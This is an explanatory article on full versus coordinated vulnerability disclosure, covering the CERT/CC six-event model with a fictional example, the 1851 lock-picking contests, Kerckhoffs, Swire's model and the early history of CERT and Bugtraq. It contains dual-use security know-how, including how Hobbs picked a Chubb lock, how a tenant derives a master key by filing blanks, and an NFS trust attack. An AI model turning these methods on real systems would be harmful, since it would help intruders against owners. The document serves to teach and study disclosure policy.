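# Full disclosure versus responsible disclosure in software security

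## What happens between finding a software flaw and fixing it?

Full disclosure and responsible disclosure are two ways of handling a software flaw. Under full disclosure, whoever finds the flaw publishes the details immediately, often with working attack code and without waiting for a fix. Under responsible disclosure, the finder tells the software's maker privately and withholds the details for a while so that the maker can fix the flaw first. The private approach is now usually called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), because "responsible" suggests that people who choose differently are irresponsible. Researchers, software companies and governments have argued about the choice for decades. Much of the argument concerns the period between someone noticing the flaw and the last user installing the fix, which outsiders rarely see.

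### One flaw, from discovery to the last update

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that lets someone break its security. Suppose a small company sells Larder, a fictional program that firms install on their own servers to store and share documents. Larder requires visitors to log in, but the programmers forgot the login check on the web address that exports all of a firm's documents as a single file. Anyone who visits that address can download the file.

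An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. For Larder, it could be a five-line script that requests the address and saves the result. A script that a researcher writes only to show that the flaw is real is a proof of concept, though a thief could run it too. A patch is a change that removes the vulnerability, in this case a new version of Larder that includes the check. Until an administrator installs the patch, she can block the address at the firm's firewall. This is a mitigation, which makes the attack harder but does not remove the flaw.

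Larder's maker never wrote down that strangers may not download the archive, and nobody would expect it to. The usual definitions cover unwritten rules like this one. *Your Vulnerability Disclosure Is Important To Us* (2023) defines disclosure as telling a party about behaviour that "violates an implicit or explicit security policy" when that party did not already know about it. "Flaw" can also be a broader term than "vulnerability". Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose *FLARE-AI*, a system for reporting problems in AI products, and use "flaw" to include safety failures and other undesirable effects, whether or not anyone meant harm.

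Say that a researcher, the finder, notices the missing check on 2 March. The vendor is whoever makes or maintains the product, which may be a company or a handful of volunteers. The users are the firms running Larder. CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, calls them deployers because they must install the patch. CERT/CC itself is a coordinator, a third party that passes reports between finders and vendors. One party often holds several of these roles. For example, a cloud provider that writes its own software is both vendor and deployer.

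The person who finds a flaw usually wants it fixed and wants credit for finding it. The vendor wants time, because a hurried patch can break something else, and sometimes wants to keep the flaw quiet, for reasons that CERT/CC says include trade secrets and bad press. Users want to stay safe without interrupting their work, and they cannot act until they know about the flaw. An attacker would most like a flaw that nobody else knows about, but will settle for one that many users have yet to patch. A coordinator tends to come in when the finder is a novice, when many vendors share the flaw, or when the finder and vendor are in a dispute, according to CERT/CC's *Reasons to Engage a Coordinator*.

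Once the report arrives, the vendor has to reproduce the flaw, work out which versions contain it, write a patch, test it and release it with a notice to customers. For a missing login check, writing the patch might take an afternoon and the other steps several weeks.

Releasing a patch does not end the danger, and may increase it for a while. Anyone can compare the old version with the new one to see what changed, and CERT/CC, in *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle*, lists that comparison among the ways the public learns of a flaw. A patch can therefore help attackers target firms that have not installed it. The patch gap is the time between a patch's release and its installation by users. During it, an administrator has to hear about the patch, find a time when the server can go down, and run the update. Even then the flaw may remain. Syed and Khan (2026), in *PHP2Shell and the Future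 of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure*, discuss an October 2026 security release for PHP, a language that runs many websites, and warn that installing the patched package does not prove that the old process has stopped running. In the same case, Amazon's cloud division reported attempts to exploit the flaw before its public disclosure, but was unsure whether they worked on real systems. A zero-day is a vulnerability that becomes known, or comes under attack, while no patch exists.

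Vendors of hosted services can skip most of this process. They run the software on their own machines, so they can fix the flaw for every user at once without having to tell anyone first.

### The finder's four choices

On 2 March the researcher is, as far as she knows, the only person aware of the flaw in Larder. She can keep it to herself or publish it now. She can also tell the vendor, and either leave the timing to them or name a date on which she will publish.

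The argument for keeping a flaw secret is that attackers cannot use what they do not know, and vendors sometimes hold finders to silence with non-disclosure agreements. But one finder's silence does not keep a flaw secret if someone else finds it too. Codenomicon, a security company, and Google both discovered Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that a large share of websites relied on, at around the same time. CERT/CC describes this as a failure of coordination, because the OpenSSL team took the second report as a sign of a leak and quickly went public. But neither finder could have kept Heartbleed secret by staying silent.

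When someone reports a flaw privately without setting a deadline, the vendor decides when to fix it. A conscientious vendor will fix it in good time, so a deadline would add little. But if the vendor is slow, or its managers see no revenue in a patch, the report can sit in a queue indefinitely. Meanwhile, the finder keeps to an embargo, the agreed period of secrecy, which by then mostly protects the vendor's reputation.

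A disclosure deadline takes control of the publication date away from the vendor. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets publication at 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. The period is shorter if there is evidence of attacks, and longer if the flaw requires a change to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system. CERT/CC says that 45 days is already tough for a large organisation and that a shorter period "won't realistically help the problem". It also argues against waiting indefinitely for a patch, because researchers who see no dependable route to publication often feel they must publish on their own to force the vendor to act. CERT/CC bases this on its experience and gives no figures. Google's flaw-hunting team, Project Zero, made 90 days the best-known period. Practically all coordinated disclosure now gives vendors some fixed period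 before publication, according to *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024).

Full disclosure starts from the idea that people have a right to know about a risk they are already running. If the Larder flaw were published, customers could block the address that same day and the vendor would have a strong reason to hurry, but attackers would read the same post. A finder can instead announce the flaw and withhold the proof of concept or other technical details, to slow attackers down until a fix is out. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* calls this limited disclosure. How much it helps depends on the flaw. It would help Larder's customers very little, because anyone told that the export page skips the login check already knows how to exploit it.

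### Six events and seventy orders

What these choices do to users depends heavily on what happens before what. Householder and Spring (2022), in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, turned that into a formal model, which CERT/CC also publishes. They reduce every case to six events:

- V, vendor aware: the vendor learns of the vulnerability, by whatever route.
- F, fix ready: the vendor has a patch that it could give to users.
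- D, fix deployed: the patch is running on the vulnerable systems.
- P, public aware: the existence of the vulnerability is public knowledge.
- X, exploit public: someone has published a method in enough detail for others to repeat it.
- A, attacks observed: there is evidence that someone has used the vulnerability against real systems.

Event X covers only exploits that have been made public, and event A covers only break-ins that someone has noticed, because Householder and Spring wanted events that the people involved can usually observe. Their list leaves out discovery because every case begins with at least one person who knows about the flaw.

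A history is the six events in some order, each occurring exactly once. Six events have 6! = 720 possible orders, but three rules exclude most of them. First, the vendor must know of the flaw before it can have a fix, and must have a fix before anyone can deploy it, so V comes before F and F before D. Only one in six arrangements of these three events has the right order, which leaves 120 histories. Second, the vendor knows at least as much as the public, so V either precedes P or immediately follows it. Third, a published exploit informs the public, so P either precedes X or immediately follows it. Together the rules leave 70 histories, and CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* lists them all. No rule restricts A, so attacks can come at any point in the order.

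Householder and Spring judge which histories are better for users by twelve preferences, each of the form "this event before that one". Each of V, F and D should come before each of P, X and A, which gives nine preferences. The other three are that the public should hear of the flaw before an exploit appears (P before X) and before attacks begin (P before A), and that exploits should appear before attacks begin (X before A).

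CERT/CC's *What Does Success Mean in CVD?* gives a reason for each of these orderings, and most are straightforward. A vendor cannot fix a flaw it doesn't know about. An exploit that circulates before the fix is ready helps attackers who lack the skill to write their own. Attacks before the fix is deployed put users at the greatest risk. The preference for X before A, meaning a public exploit before attacks, is less obvious. It means only that attackers have a bigger advantage when they attack before the exploit is public than when they attack afterward. CERT/CC says it is not recommending that people publish exploits.

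A history's score is the number of the twelve it satisfies. The best history, V, F, D, P, X, A, scores twelve. The worst, A, X, P, V, F, D, scores zero. In that history, attacks come first, then the exploit becomes public, the public and the vendor learn of the flaw from it, and only then does work on a fix begin. Larder will rarely score twelve because its customers install patches themselves and cannot install one they have not heard of, so D normally can't come before P. Hosted services and programs that update themselves can score twelve.

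Some good outcomes are also much likelier than others by luck alone. CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories* uses a baseline in which, at each step, every event the rules permit is equally likely to come next. Four events can happen first (V, P, X or A), so A comes first with probability 1/4. Three can follow it, so X comes next with probability 1/3, and the rules then fix the order of the rest. The worst history therefore has a probability of 1/12. In the best history, more than one event is possible at each of the first five steps, so its probability is only 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/384, which makes the worst history 32 times as likely as the best.

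On the same baseline, the vendor learns of the flaw before attacks begin in 75% of cases, but the patch is deployed before the public learns of the flaw in only 3.7%. A vendor that knew of a flaw before attackers struck may therefore just have been lucky, while one that deployed its patch everywhere before the news broke probably did something right. Householder and Spring measure skill on each preference as the observed rate minus the chance rate, divided by one minus the chance rate, so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means success every time. The baseline assumes equal odds at every step for convenience, though nobody supposes that real attackers and vendors behave that way.

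### The same flaw under each choice

The dates for Larder rest on a few assumptions. A criminal gang will find the missing check independently around the start of September if the vendor hasn't fixed it by then, and a victim will notice on 10 September. A vendor in a hurry needs 20 days to produce a patch, and practically all customers will have installed it 30 days after it is announced. The vendor will put off the work until its autumn release unless it has a deadline, in which case it will finish the patch on 18 May and announce it on 20 May. The finder will then publish her proof of concept on 31 May, 90 days after her report.

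| Event | Silence | Private report, no deadline | Private report, 90-day deadline | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor aware (V) | 12 Sep | 2 Mar | 2 Mar | 2 Mar |
| Fix ready (F) | 2 Oct | 2 Oct | 18 May | 22 Mar |
| Fix deployed (D) | 1 Nov | 1 Nov | 19 Jun | 21 Apr |
| Public aware (P) | 15 Sep | 15 Sep | 20 May | 2 Mar |
| Exploit public (X) | 18 Sep | 18 Sep | 31 May | 2 Mar |
| Attacks observed (A) | 10 Sep | 10 Sep | 3 Jun | 4 Mar |
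| Order | A, V, P, X, F, D | V, A, P, X, F, D | V, F, P, X, A, D | X, P, V, A, F, D |
| Preferences met (of 12) | 3 | 4 | 9 | 3 |

The private report without a deadline scores one point more than silence, but every customer fares the same under both. The extra point reflects the six months in which the vendor knew about the flaw and did nothing. If the vendor had acted promptly, that column would have been close to the one beside it, so the gap between the two depends on an assumption about how quickly vendors act.

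The deadline column loses points because the proof of concept comes out while some customers are still updating. If the finder holds it until the end of June and attacks begin only after that, the order becomes V, F, P, D, X, A and the score rises to 11. If attackers find the flaw by comparing versions and attack in early June anyway, the score stays at 9 even though she waited. The vendor might also miss the deadline, and the finder would then have to publish without a patch or admit that the deadline was a bluff. If she publishes on 31 May, an exploit and attacks follow within days, and the patch comes only later, the order is V, P, X, A, F, D and the score is 6.

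Silence and full disclosure tie at 3, but a supporter of full disclosure could fairly object to the scoring. Publishing in March got every customer patched by late April. Under silence, customers did not hear of the hole until mid-September, and the last of them installed the patch at the start of November. CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* acknowledges that the model covers the order of events but ignores the time between them. A supporter of silence could object that the gang might never have found the hole, in which case silence would have harmed nobody, while publication brought attacks within two days. That objection depends on how likely rediscovery is, which the model cannot take into account because every one of its seventy histories contains an attack.

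Real cases often lack some of the six events. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020), in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, studied 75,807 vulnerabilities over six years and found public exploits for 3,164 of them, about 4%. Flaws that cannot be fixed never reach F.

*The CVE Wayback Machine* (Pauley, Barford and McDaniel, 2023) is an outside test of the model. The researchers recorded incoming traffic on a changing set of cloud servers from March 2021 to March 2023, identified attacks on 63 newly published vulnerabilities, and dated the six events for each. The fix was deployed before the first attack in 56% of cases, against 19% by chance, a skill of 0.46. It was deployed before the public knew of the vulnerability in 13%, against 4% by chance. Exploit code was public before the first attack (X before A) in 39% of cases, against 50% by chance, the only one of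 the nine measured preferences that was met less often than chance.

Their "fix", however, was a rule for intrusion-detection systems, which recognise an attack in network traffic, and they assumed that everyone installed each rule as soon as it appeared. Such a rule is a mitigation, and deploying it is much faster than persuading thousands of administrators to update a server. The 56% is therefore weak evidence of how often patches arrive before attacks. The length of the gap between attack and defence is more informative than the rate. Where attacks came first, they often did so by only a few days, which the six-event score treats the same as two years.

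## Does keeping weaknesses secret make a system safer?

Relying on attackers' ignorance to protect a system is called "security through obscurity", a phrase that people in computer security nearly always use as an insult. The dispute over whether it works is older than software. Locksmiths argued about it in 1851, over two locks that the British public believed nobody could pick.

### Two locks in London

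Alfred Charles Hobbs represented the New York lock-maker Day & Newell at the Great Exhibition of 1851 in London. He told a group of scientific men that every lock made in Britain was easy to pick, and opened one of Chubb's "detector" locks in front of them within minutes. People who had not been there doubted that the trial was fair, so on 21 July he wrote to Chubb that he would try again the next day on a Chubb lock guarding a vault in Westminster. Nobody from the firm came. Eleven witnesses certified that he opened the lock in 25 minutes and locked it again in seven, without damage.

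*Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (Hobbs and Dodd, 1853) describes step by step how Hobbs picked the Chubb lock. Six tumblers, small levers that the key lifts to different heights, held the bolt in place. When all six are at the right height, a stud on the bolt can slide past them. Hobbs used a weighted lever to pull constantly on the bolt, which pressed the stud against whichever tumbler stuck out slightly further than the rest. He raised that tumbler until it came free, felt for the next one that was binding, and repeated this until the bolt slid back.

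The treatise distinguishes this "mechanical" picking from the "arithmetical" kind, in which the thief tries every combination. Day & Newell's own bank lock had a key with movable pieces. At one arrangement a minute, a thief would need twelve hours to try every arrangement of six pieces, seven years for ten and 2.5 million years for fifteen. These times apply only if the thief has to get every piece right at once, and Hobbs worked out the tumblers one at a time.

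Bramah, the other famous firm, had for decades shown a padlock in its Piccadilly window with an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could make an instrument to open it. Three arbitrators sealed the lock between boards, so Hobbs could reach only the keyhole, and left him alone with it. It had eighteen sliders with false notches to mislead a picker, and he recorded the position of each on a strip of brass so he could resume the next morning. He opened it on 23 August, after 51 hours of work spread over sixteen days. Bramah paid, but protested in writing that nobody had watched him work and that he had screwed apparatus to the woodwork that he could not have fixed to an iron door without discovery. The lock also turned out to be forty years old, with iron sliders where newer ones had steel.

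*The spectacle of security* (Churchill, 2015), a history of these contests, describes a press that was fascinated but uneasy. *The Times* feared that the taste for lock-picking would spread to the wrong class of people, and some journalists left the method out of their reports. *Fraser's Magazine* complained in 1852 that Hobbs had "taught every lock-picker in England how to do it". Yet the same article pointed out that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had explained the method nearly twenty years earlier. Even before that, someone had advertised in the newspapers that he would open Bramah locks for people who had lost their keys, and the firm had added the false notches in response. Customers went on buying the locks as unpickable for years after the weakness appeared in print.

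### The argument of 1853

Charles Tomlinson edited the treatise, George Dodd assembled it, and Hobbs read and corrected every sheet. Hobbs was by then selling locks of his own design in England, so he stood to gain from doubts about other makers' locks. The opening chapter argues against "well-meaning persons" who thought that discussing insecure locks would teach dishonesty, on the grounds that thieves "know already much more than we can teach them". It argues that honest people need to hear of a weak lock because the dishonest will be the first to use the knowledge. As a comparison, it says that the recent exposure of how dairymen adulterated London milk made buyers careful without teaching the dairymen anything. It adds that open discussion stimulates invention and that any harm "will be much more than counterbalanced by good". The French naturalist Réaumur had made part of the case in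 a work of 1767, where he asked whether he was giving lessons to thieves and answered that they were better at opening doors than he was.

Events bore out the claim about invention. Chubb brought out three improved locks, one of which combined a barrel and a curtain to keep picking tools out of the keyhole. Another inventor had patented that combination in 1846, so the remedy was available five years before the firm's embarrassment. Churchill finds a burst of lock patents in the 1850s, though he attributes some of it to a new patent law.

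The treatise's claim that thieves were already expert lock-pickers looks shakier. The safe-maker George Price searched for a case of a thief picking a good modern lock and found none. When he examined 36 recent safe-breakings a decade later, only two had involved picking. So Hobbs had not armed the burglars, but they do not seem to have been experts already either. They had easier methods, such as copying the keys, as the men who robbed the South-Eastern Railway of its bullion did in 1855, or hammering wedges into the safe door, as a gang did at a Cornhill jeweller's in 1865. Churchill thinks the contests even did some damage, because they kept manufacturers busy with locks while the safes around them stayed weak. Publication did little harm here mainly because picking was a poor way to rob a bank, but publishing a flaw that offered an easy way in might have done more.

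### What Kerckhoffs and Shannon add

Hobbs's employers also challenged others to pick the Day & Newell lock. A locksmith named Garbutt saw the lock in pieces, kept a similar one to study, and had thirty days alone with the real one. The only secret was how Hobbs had arranged the key's ten movable pieces. Garbutt failed, although the American locksmith Linus Yale later picked a lock of this design, according to the Linda Hall Library.

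Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, set much the same test for military ciphers in an 1883 article. Petitcolas's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* states that a cipher's security must lie only in the choice of its keys, and that the designer should treat everything else as public knowledge. An army that uses a cipher in every headquarters will eventually lose a manual or a machine to the enemy. It can replace a key overnight, but replacing the whole system may take years.

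Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, built the same assumption into his 1949 theory of ciphers, usually quoted as "the enemy knows the system". Shannon's enemy knows every transformation the cipher can perform and how likely each key is, but not which key is in use. Each intercepted letter then makes some keys more probable and others less. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has 26! keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, but around fifty letters of intercepted English usually leave only one plausible message. As with a lock's tumblers, the number of combinations is a poor measure of security if the attacker can narrow them down step by step. Shannon admitted that his assumption was pessimistic, but defended it as safe for that reason and as realistic in the long run, since enemies eventually learn how a system works.

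Secrecy can also keep defenders from learning that their system has been broken. ARCSI (2019), a French association of cipher specialists, recounts a meeting between Fritz Nebel, who designed a German field cipher of the First World War, and Georges Painvin, the French analyst who broke it. When Painvin said he had been reading most of the messages, Nebel could hardly believe it.

None of this yet shows that anyone should publish a flaw in a product people are using. Kerckhoffs advised designers not to depend on secrecy before a system goes into service, which is different from telling them to publish everything. Neither he nor Shannon was discussing what to do about a system that has already failed the test. Larder, the fictional document store with the missing login check, has failed it. Its customers' archives are safe only until someone tries the export address, and customers can't change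 that address as they would a key because they all share it. If the finder publishes it, she removes their only protection. Kerckhoffs's advice supports publication only if attackers already know of the flaw or soon will, and if someone who learns of it from the publication can do something about it in time. It also matters whether telling the vendor privately would have achieved the same with less risk.

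### Blaze and the master key

In 2003 Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at AT&T Labs, published *Rights Amplification in Master-Keyed Mechanical Locks*. The paper concerns buildings where each tenant's key opens one door and the manager's master key opens them all. In an ordinary pin-tumbler lock, the key turns when the cut at each position along its blade lifts a pin to the right height. Locksmiths add the master key by giving the pins a second working height. But each pin moves independently, so the lock also opens with a key that has the master's cut at one position and the tenant's cuts everywhere else.

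A tenant can exploit this with a file and a few blank keys. She copies her own key but leaves the first position uncut, then files that position down one step at a time, trying the door after each step. If the door opens at a depth other than her own, she has found the master key's cut at that position, and if it never does, the two keys share the same cut there. She repeats this at the other positions, and anyone watching sees only a tenant at her own door. With six positions and ten possible depths, there are a million possible keys, but she needs at most 6 × 9 = 54 trials to work out the master key.

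Many locksmiths were angry with Blaze. Some told him that the trade had known of the trick for years, and others that he had taught it to burglars. The first complaint weakens the second, because if the trade had known for years, dishonest locksmiths had known too, while building managers had not. Blaze pointed his critics to the passage from the 1853 treatise. The stronger objection was that managers had no easy fix, since they could not download a patch, and changing every lock in a building is slow and expensive. Still, a manager who read the paper could stop relying on master keys for the most important rooms, which she had no reason to do before.

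### When disclosure helps the defender

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) opens with two conflicting slogans. Computer security people say that there is no security through obscurity, while the wartime slogan was that loose lips sink ships. Peter Swire, a law professor who had been President Clinton's chief counsellor for privacy, thought both could be right because they rest on different assumptions about who gains from the information. He asked whether a disclosure helps attackers a little or a lot, and whether it helps defenders a little or a lot, which gives four cases.

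| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source: a bug in code that anyone can read | Information sharing: a warning that several banks need about an attack under way |
| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain: a street map | Military: a troopship's sailing date |

People who argue for full disclosure usually put software flaws in the top left cell. The Larder flaw belongs in the top right, because a post about it would help thieves as much as customers. The natural response to a flaw in that cell is to tell only the people who can act on it, which is hard when they are thousands of strangers.

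Swire decides which cell a case belongs in mainly by distinguishing a first attack from a repeated one. A pit hidden under leaves will catch the first intruder, but not the tenth if earlier ones escaped and warned others. Secrecy therefore helps less the more often attackers can try a defence, the more they learn from each try, and the more freely they share what they learn. It helps more if the defender can keep changing the defence. Secrecy protects mass-market software poorly because anyone who buys a copy can attack it in private as often as they like and lose nothing by failing. It also protects firewalls and ciphers poorly. It works better for surveillance, because people who don't know about a hidden microphone learn nothing about it by talking near it. Bramah's protest was about repeated attempts, since Hobbs had sixteen undisturbed days to learn from his mistakes. A burglar would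 not get that long at a bank's front door, but could easily have bought a Bramah lock and practised at home.

*Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a favourable review on the Shostack + Friends Blog, calls the model "semi-mathematical" because each factor is rated high or low and not given a number. The model can show what two people disagree about, but not which of them is right about a particular flaw.

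Swire (2004) announced his article in a post titled *New paper on Security and Obscurity* on a mailing list called Full Disclosure, where Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity sent a hostile reply. Swire had concluded that there was no logical or necessary difference between computer security and physical security. Aitel called this "simply wrong". He argued that people notice when someone steals their chair but may never find out that someone has broken into their computer. He also worried about the article's effect on the law and advised Swire to consider not publishing it. The difference Aitel described is real but one of degree, since the railway also still had all its keys after the robbers copied them. It matters a great deal in practice, though, because defenders may not be able to tell that a secret has been stolen.

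### Obscurity as an extra layer

Kerckhoffs wanted a system to remain secure if its design became known, but he did not ask its owner to publish the design. A bank that keeps its vault plan private, or a firm that hides which version of a program its server runs, makes an attacker spend longer investigating and perhaps get caught. Even the 1853 treatise withholds a method of attack. It mentions that a skilled thief with access to Edmund Denison's new lock while it stood open might be able to make a false key, by a method that it is "not advisable to publish". Denison offered to explain the remedy privately to any manufacturer who wanted to make the lock.

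A layer of secrecy prevents people who might have spotted a mistake from looking for it. The owner may also start to treat the secret as the main defence. The reason for secrecy may not be security at all. Swire's follow-up article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, distinguishes security motives from competitive ones, and a vendor that asks the finder of a flaw to keep quiet may have both.

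A simple check is to ask what would happen if the secret leaked. A bank whose vault plan leaks still has a vault, but if Larder's export address leaks, nothing else protects its customers' files. Secrecy's value as an extra layer therefore cannot justify leaving a flaw in place, though it can justify withholding the details for a few weeks while someone fixes it. When subscribers to Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993, applied the lock-makers' arguments to software, they disputed whether vendors would use those weeks to fix the flaws.

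Publishing a weakness in something already in use is likely to help its users more than their attackers if:

- attackers know about it already, or could find it cheaply by trying things out on a copy;
- the vendor can fix it, or users can protect themselves without a fix;
- they can do so before many attackers put the published details to use;
- a private report has failed, or there is nobody suitable to report it to.

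## How did full disclosure begin?

Full disclosure began as a complaint by system administrators about an organisation founded to help them. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself from one Unix machine to the next, partly through flaws in their mail and user-lookup software. Congress's auditors, the GAO, found in *Computer Security* (1989) that it infected up to 6,000 computers within hours. University experts cleared it from most sites in two days, and it did no permanent damage, though the auditors thought it could have done a great deal with a few changes. According to GAO's testimony to Congress (1989), the lack of a focal point for internet security helped the worm spread.

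### CERT and the closed lists

According to *Communications of the ACM*, two officials at DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that had paid for much of the network, wrote a confidential memo within days proposing a response team that would work around the clock. DARPA chose a home for the team on 14 November, according to Claims Journal (2015), when its deputy director for research ran into the head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, was public by 6 December. DARPA (1988) explained that no single organisation could employ enough experts for every kind of computer, so CERT would put outside experts, site managers and manufacturers in touch with one another. Its staff ran the coordination centre now known as CERT/CC, which DeHart (1989) described as a single point of contact available 24 hours a day.

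Before full disclosure, administrators had places to discuss security flaws, but access was restricted. In a 1984 post titled *unix security*, a company administrator complained that news of known holes spread by word of mouth and seldom reached the people who needed it. But he accepted that posting it openly would help "the baddies" more, and the usual compromise was a mailing list with restricted membership. The rules in *Unix Security Mailing List reborn*, from February 1987, admitted people who held the all-powerful "root" account on a machine run by a business, government body or educational institution. Home machines and student-run workstations did not count. Applicants had to send the form from the root account to prove they controlled the machine.

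That proof soon stopped being convincing. Burt (1988), in *How to join the Secure Unix Security Mailing List*, revived one such list a month after the worm and added a second step to the application. Neil Gorsuch ran another, often called Zardoz after his computer. By October 1989, Gorsuch, in *Security mailing list*, no longer trusted mail from an unknown root account, because workstations had become common and were easy to break into. He checked applicants against the network's registers of site contacts instead. Gorsuch said that he did not believe in security through obscurity, but he also would not spread "cracking" methods to the whole world as soon as they became known, and he thought his list was an excellent compromise. Its members did get real attack methods, and a later Bugtraq subscriber who signed himself al recalled that several exploits had circulated on Zardoz and a similar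 list called Core before Bugtraq existed.

CERT took a stricter approach. It passed each report to the vendors whose products had the flaw and waited for them to produce patches, with no deadline after which it would publish anyway. It then sent out an advisory that listed the affected product and where to get the patch, but not how the flaw worked. This caused trouble even for careful readers, because vendors had built many versions of Unix from the same original code and a flaw in one was often present in others. Carl Corey (1994), in *Pro Disclosure*, agreed with another subscriber that an advisory listing only the patched versions was no help to anyone running a different one, because they could not work out whether they had the same bug.

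Waiting also did harm when attacks had already started. Barry Shein, who ran an internet provider, said he had told CERT in July 1993 how intruders were using a feature of Sun's version of Unix to record passwords as they crossed the network. CERT warned the public seven months later. In the meantime, Shein wrote, "tens of thousands" of sites had been broken into, though he gave no source for that figure. John Hawkinson (1994) replied from Panix, a New York provider that had suffered the same attack in mid-October. Panix had announced its break-in publicly, against CERT's advice, and many administrators wrote back that the same thing had happened to them. CERT could have warned people without waiting for a patch, because administrators could remove the feature, which would at least make the intruders' work harder.

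### A list that anyone could join

Scott Chasin started Bugtraq in late 1993, although Shepherd (2003), in *How do we define Responsible Disclosure?*, dates it to the late 1990s, and others credit a later moderator. In a message written only about three months after the list began, Hawkinson says Chasin started it "late last year". The earliest surviving messages in Bugtraq's own archive (1993) date from 16 November, which fits the usual founding date of 5 November.

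The archive opens with an argument over a CERT advisory about a flaw in xterm, a program that opens a command window on Unix. A subscriber named Peter Shipley had posted the commands that exploited the flaw. A reader at the University of Florida, bb (1993), thanked him for giving exactly the information he wanted "without a bunch of legal noise" and wondered whether people could write such posts so that others could paste them straight into an automated testing system. Testing was one of the main reasons administrators gave for wanting exploits, since running one against your own machine was the quickest way to find out whether it was vulnerable.

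Under Chasin's rules, the list was for "*detailed* discussion of UNIX security holes: what they are, how to exploit" them, and how to fix them. It was not for discussing how to crack other people's systems. Everything went into a public archive, and contributors were responsible for their own words. Hawkinson thought the important difference from a private administrators' list was that anyone could read it.

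The list was less stable than its reputation suggests. Chasin's computer was down from December 1993 until early 1994, and a stand-in ran the list until the end of January 1995, when he handed it back (kevintx, 1995, *list leadership*). A week later, Chasin threatened to remove anyone who posted off topic and to ban their entire domain (Chasin, 1995, *Message from the moderator*). In June, he announced in *MESSAGE FROM MODERATOR* that he would approve every message himself because of the "ridiculous amount of noise". He then dropped out of contact, and in May 1996 Aleph One announced in *BUGTRAQ IS BACK* that he was taking over until Chasin returned. Aleph One (Elias Levy) stayed for more than five years, which probably explains why people sometimes call him the founder. His rules explicitly invited exploit programs as well as patches and advisories.

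In 1993, a month after Bugtraq began, Dan Farmer of Sun Microsystems and Wietse Venema of Eindhoven University of Technology published *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into It*. They advised administrators to examine their own machines as an intruder would, and gave the commands for doing so. In one example, a server shares its users' home directories with any computer. The intruder connects to the guest user's directory, creates a user on his own machine with the same identity number, and can then write to the guest's files. He adds a line to one of them so that the server trusts his machine, then logs in as the guest without a password.

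Few of these weaknesses were secret. Many were settings that administrators could correct the same day, so publishing them was much easier to justify than publishing an exploit for a flaw that only the vendor could patch. Farmer and Venema also promised a tool to check for such weaknesses automatically, which they released in 1995 as SATAN. It renewed the same argument, because people could use it just as well to find weaknesses in other people's machines.

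### The argument over CERT in 1994

In spring 1994 the complaints about CERT grew so loud that Paul Vixie, who wrote and maintained widely used Unix software, defended it on Bugtraq. Vixie (1994) described what he thought generally happened. An attacker finds a hole and many others start using it, until some honest person notices and tells CERT. CERT tells the vendors, and some write a patch while others ignore the message. CERT then announces the hole, with the patches and suggested workarounds but no details. The remaining attackers learn of it and use it, and eventually the defenders work out what the hole was.

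Vixie also wanted the defenders to learn the details sooner. But he said nobody could give information "to _just_the_good_guys_", or at least to enough of them to matter, so he thought CERT came close to doing the least evil. He asked anyone with a better approach to describe it, and acknowledged that the last major hole CERT had reported was "one of mine".

His account is a strange defence of secrecy, because in it many attackers are using the hole before CERT hears about it. CERT's silence could only hold back attackers who hadn't yet found out. There may have been many of them, though, and an advisory with a working exploit would have reached them before most sites had installed a fix. Whether silence was worth it depended on the size of each group, which nobody on the list knew. Bennett Todd and others in the thread wanted more people working on fixes once attacks were widespread. One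 subscriber, quoted by Steve Simmons (1994), called it "seriously irresponsible" not to inform administrators at that point, and recalled that this was why Bugtraq began. Simmons agreed, but thought CERT and Bugtraq did different jobs and that subscribers should stop bashing CERT.

Perry Metzger (1994) objected to CERT's secrecy for practical reasons. He was responsible for security at a large brokerage and trading firm when news came of a flaw in sendmail, the program that carried most internet mail, and he had to decide whether to cut off work that depended on the internet. He called CERT and asked whether the flaw could reach a machine that outsiders could not connect to directly, whether removing one component would fix it, and whether it gave an intruder full control. Each time the answer was "We can't tell you." Nobody could tell him how to prove that he was trustworthy. He eventually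 got what he needed from friends and people he knew at Sun. CERT's secrecy had not kept the details from well-connected people, but an administrator with fewer contacts would have been stuck.

Gene Spafford, a Purdue professor who had analysed the Morris worm, replied for the response teams. He wrote that many administrators had less than a year's experience with Unix, so fixes had to work for people who needed simple instructions, while real experts would never be satisfied with the detail they got. He also disputed the central argument for full disclosure, because he thought few slow vendors would respond faster, or at all, to wide publicity. Chasin closed the thread on 2 May and endorsed Spafford's summary that CERT was neither "evil incarnate" nor useless, and that the main problem was the people breaking in (Chasin, 1994).

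By the end of the year, subscribers could test Spafford's doubt against the advisories of a group called 8lgm, which had been posting full exploit details. David Miller (1994) preferred 8lgm to CERT because he thought its "credible threat" of early publication forced vendors to react. Jim Littlefield said that CERT kept quiet until the vendor had a fix, which sometimes took years. He said an 8lgm post left him scrambling to disable something, but at least it told him whether he was vulnerable.

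Vendors and victims had a different view of 8lgm. In a message quoted by Richard Huddleston (1994), an employee of SCO, which sold a version of Unix, complained that the group had refused to wait while SCO worked frantically on patches. Jason Matthews (1994) was replying to a subscriber who said that intruders had used 8lgm's advisories to take over sites and wipe out files. The SCO complaint gives some support to both sides, since the threat of publication made SCO work hard on patches but didn't help customers if 8lgm published before the patches were ready.

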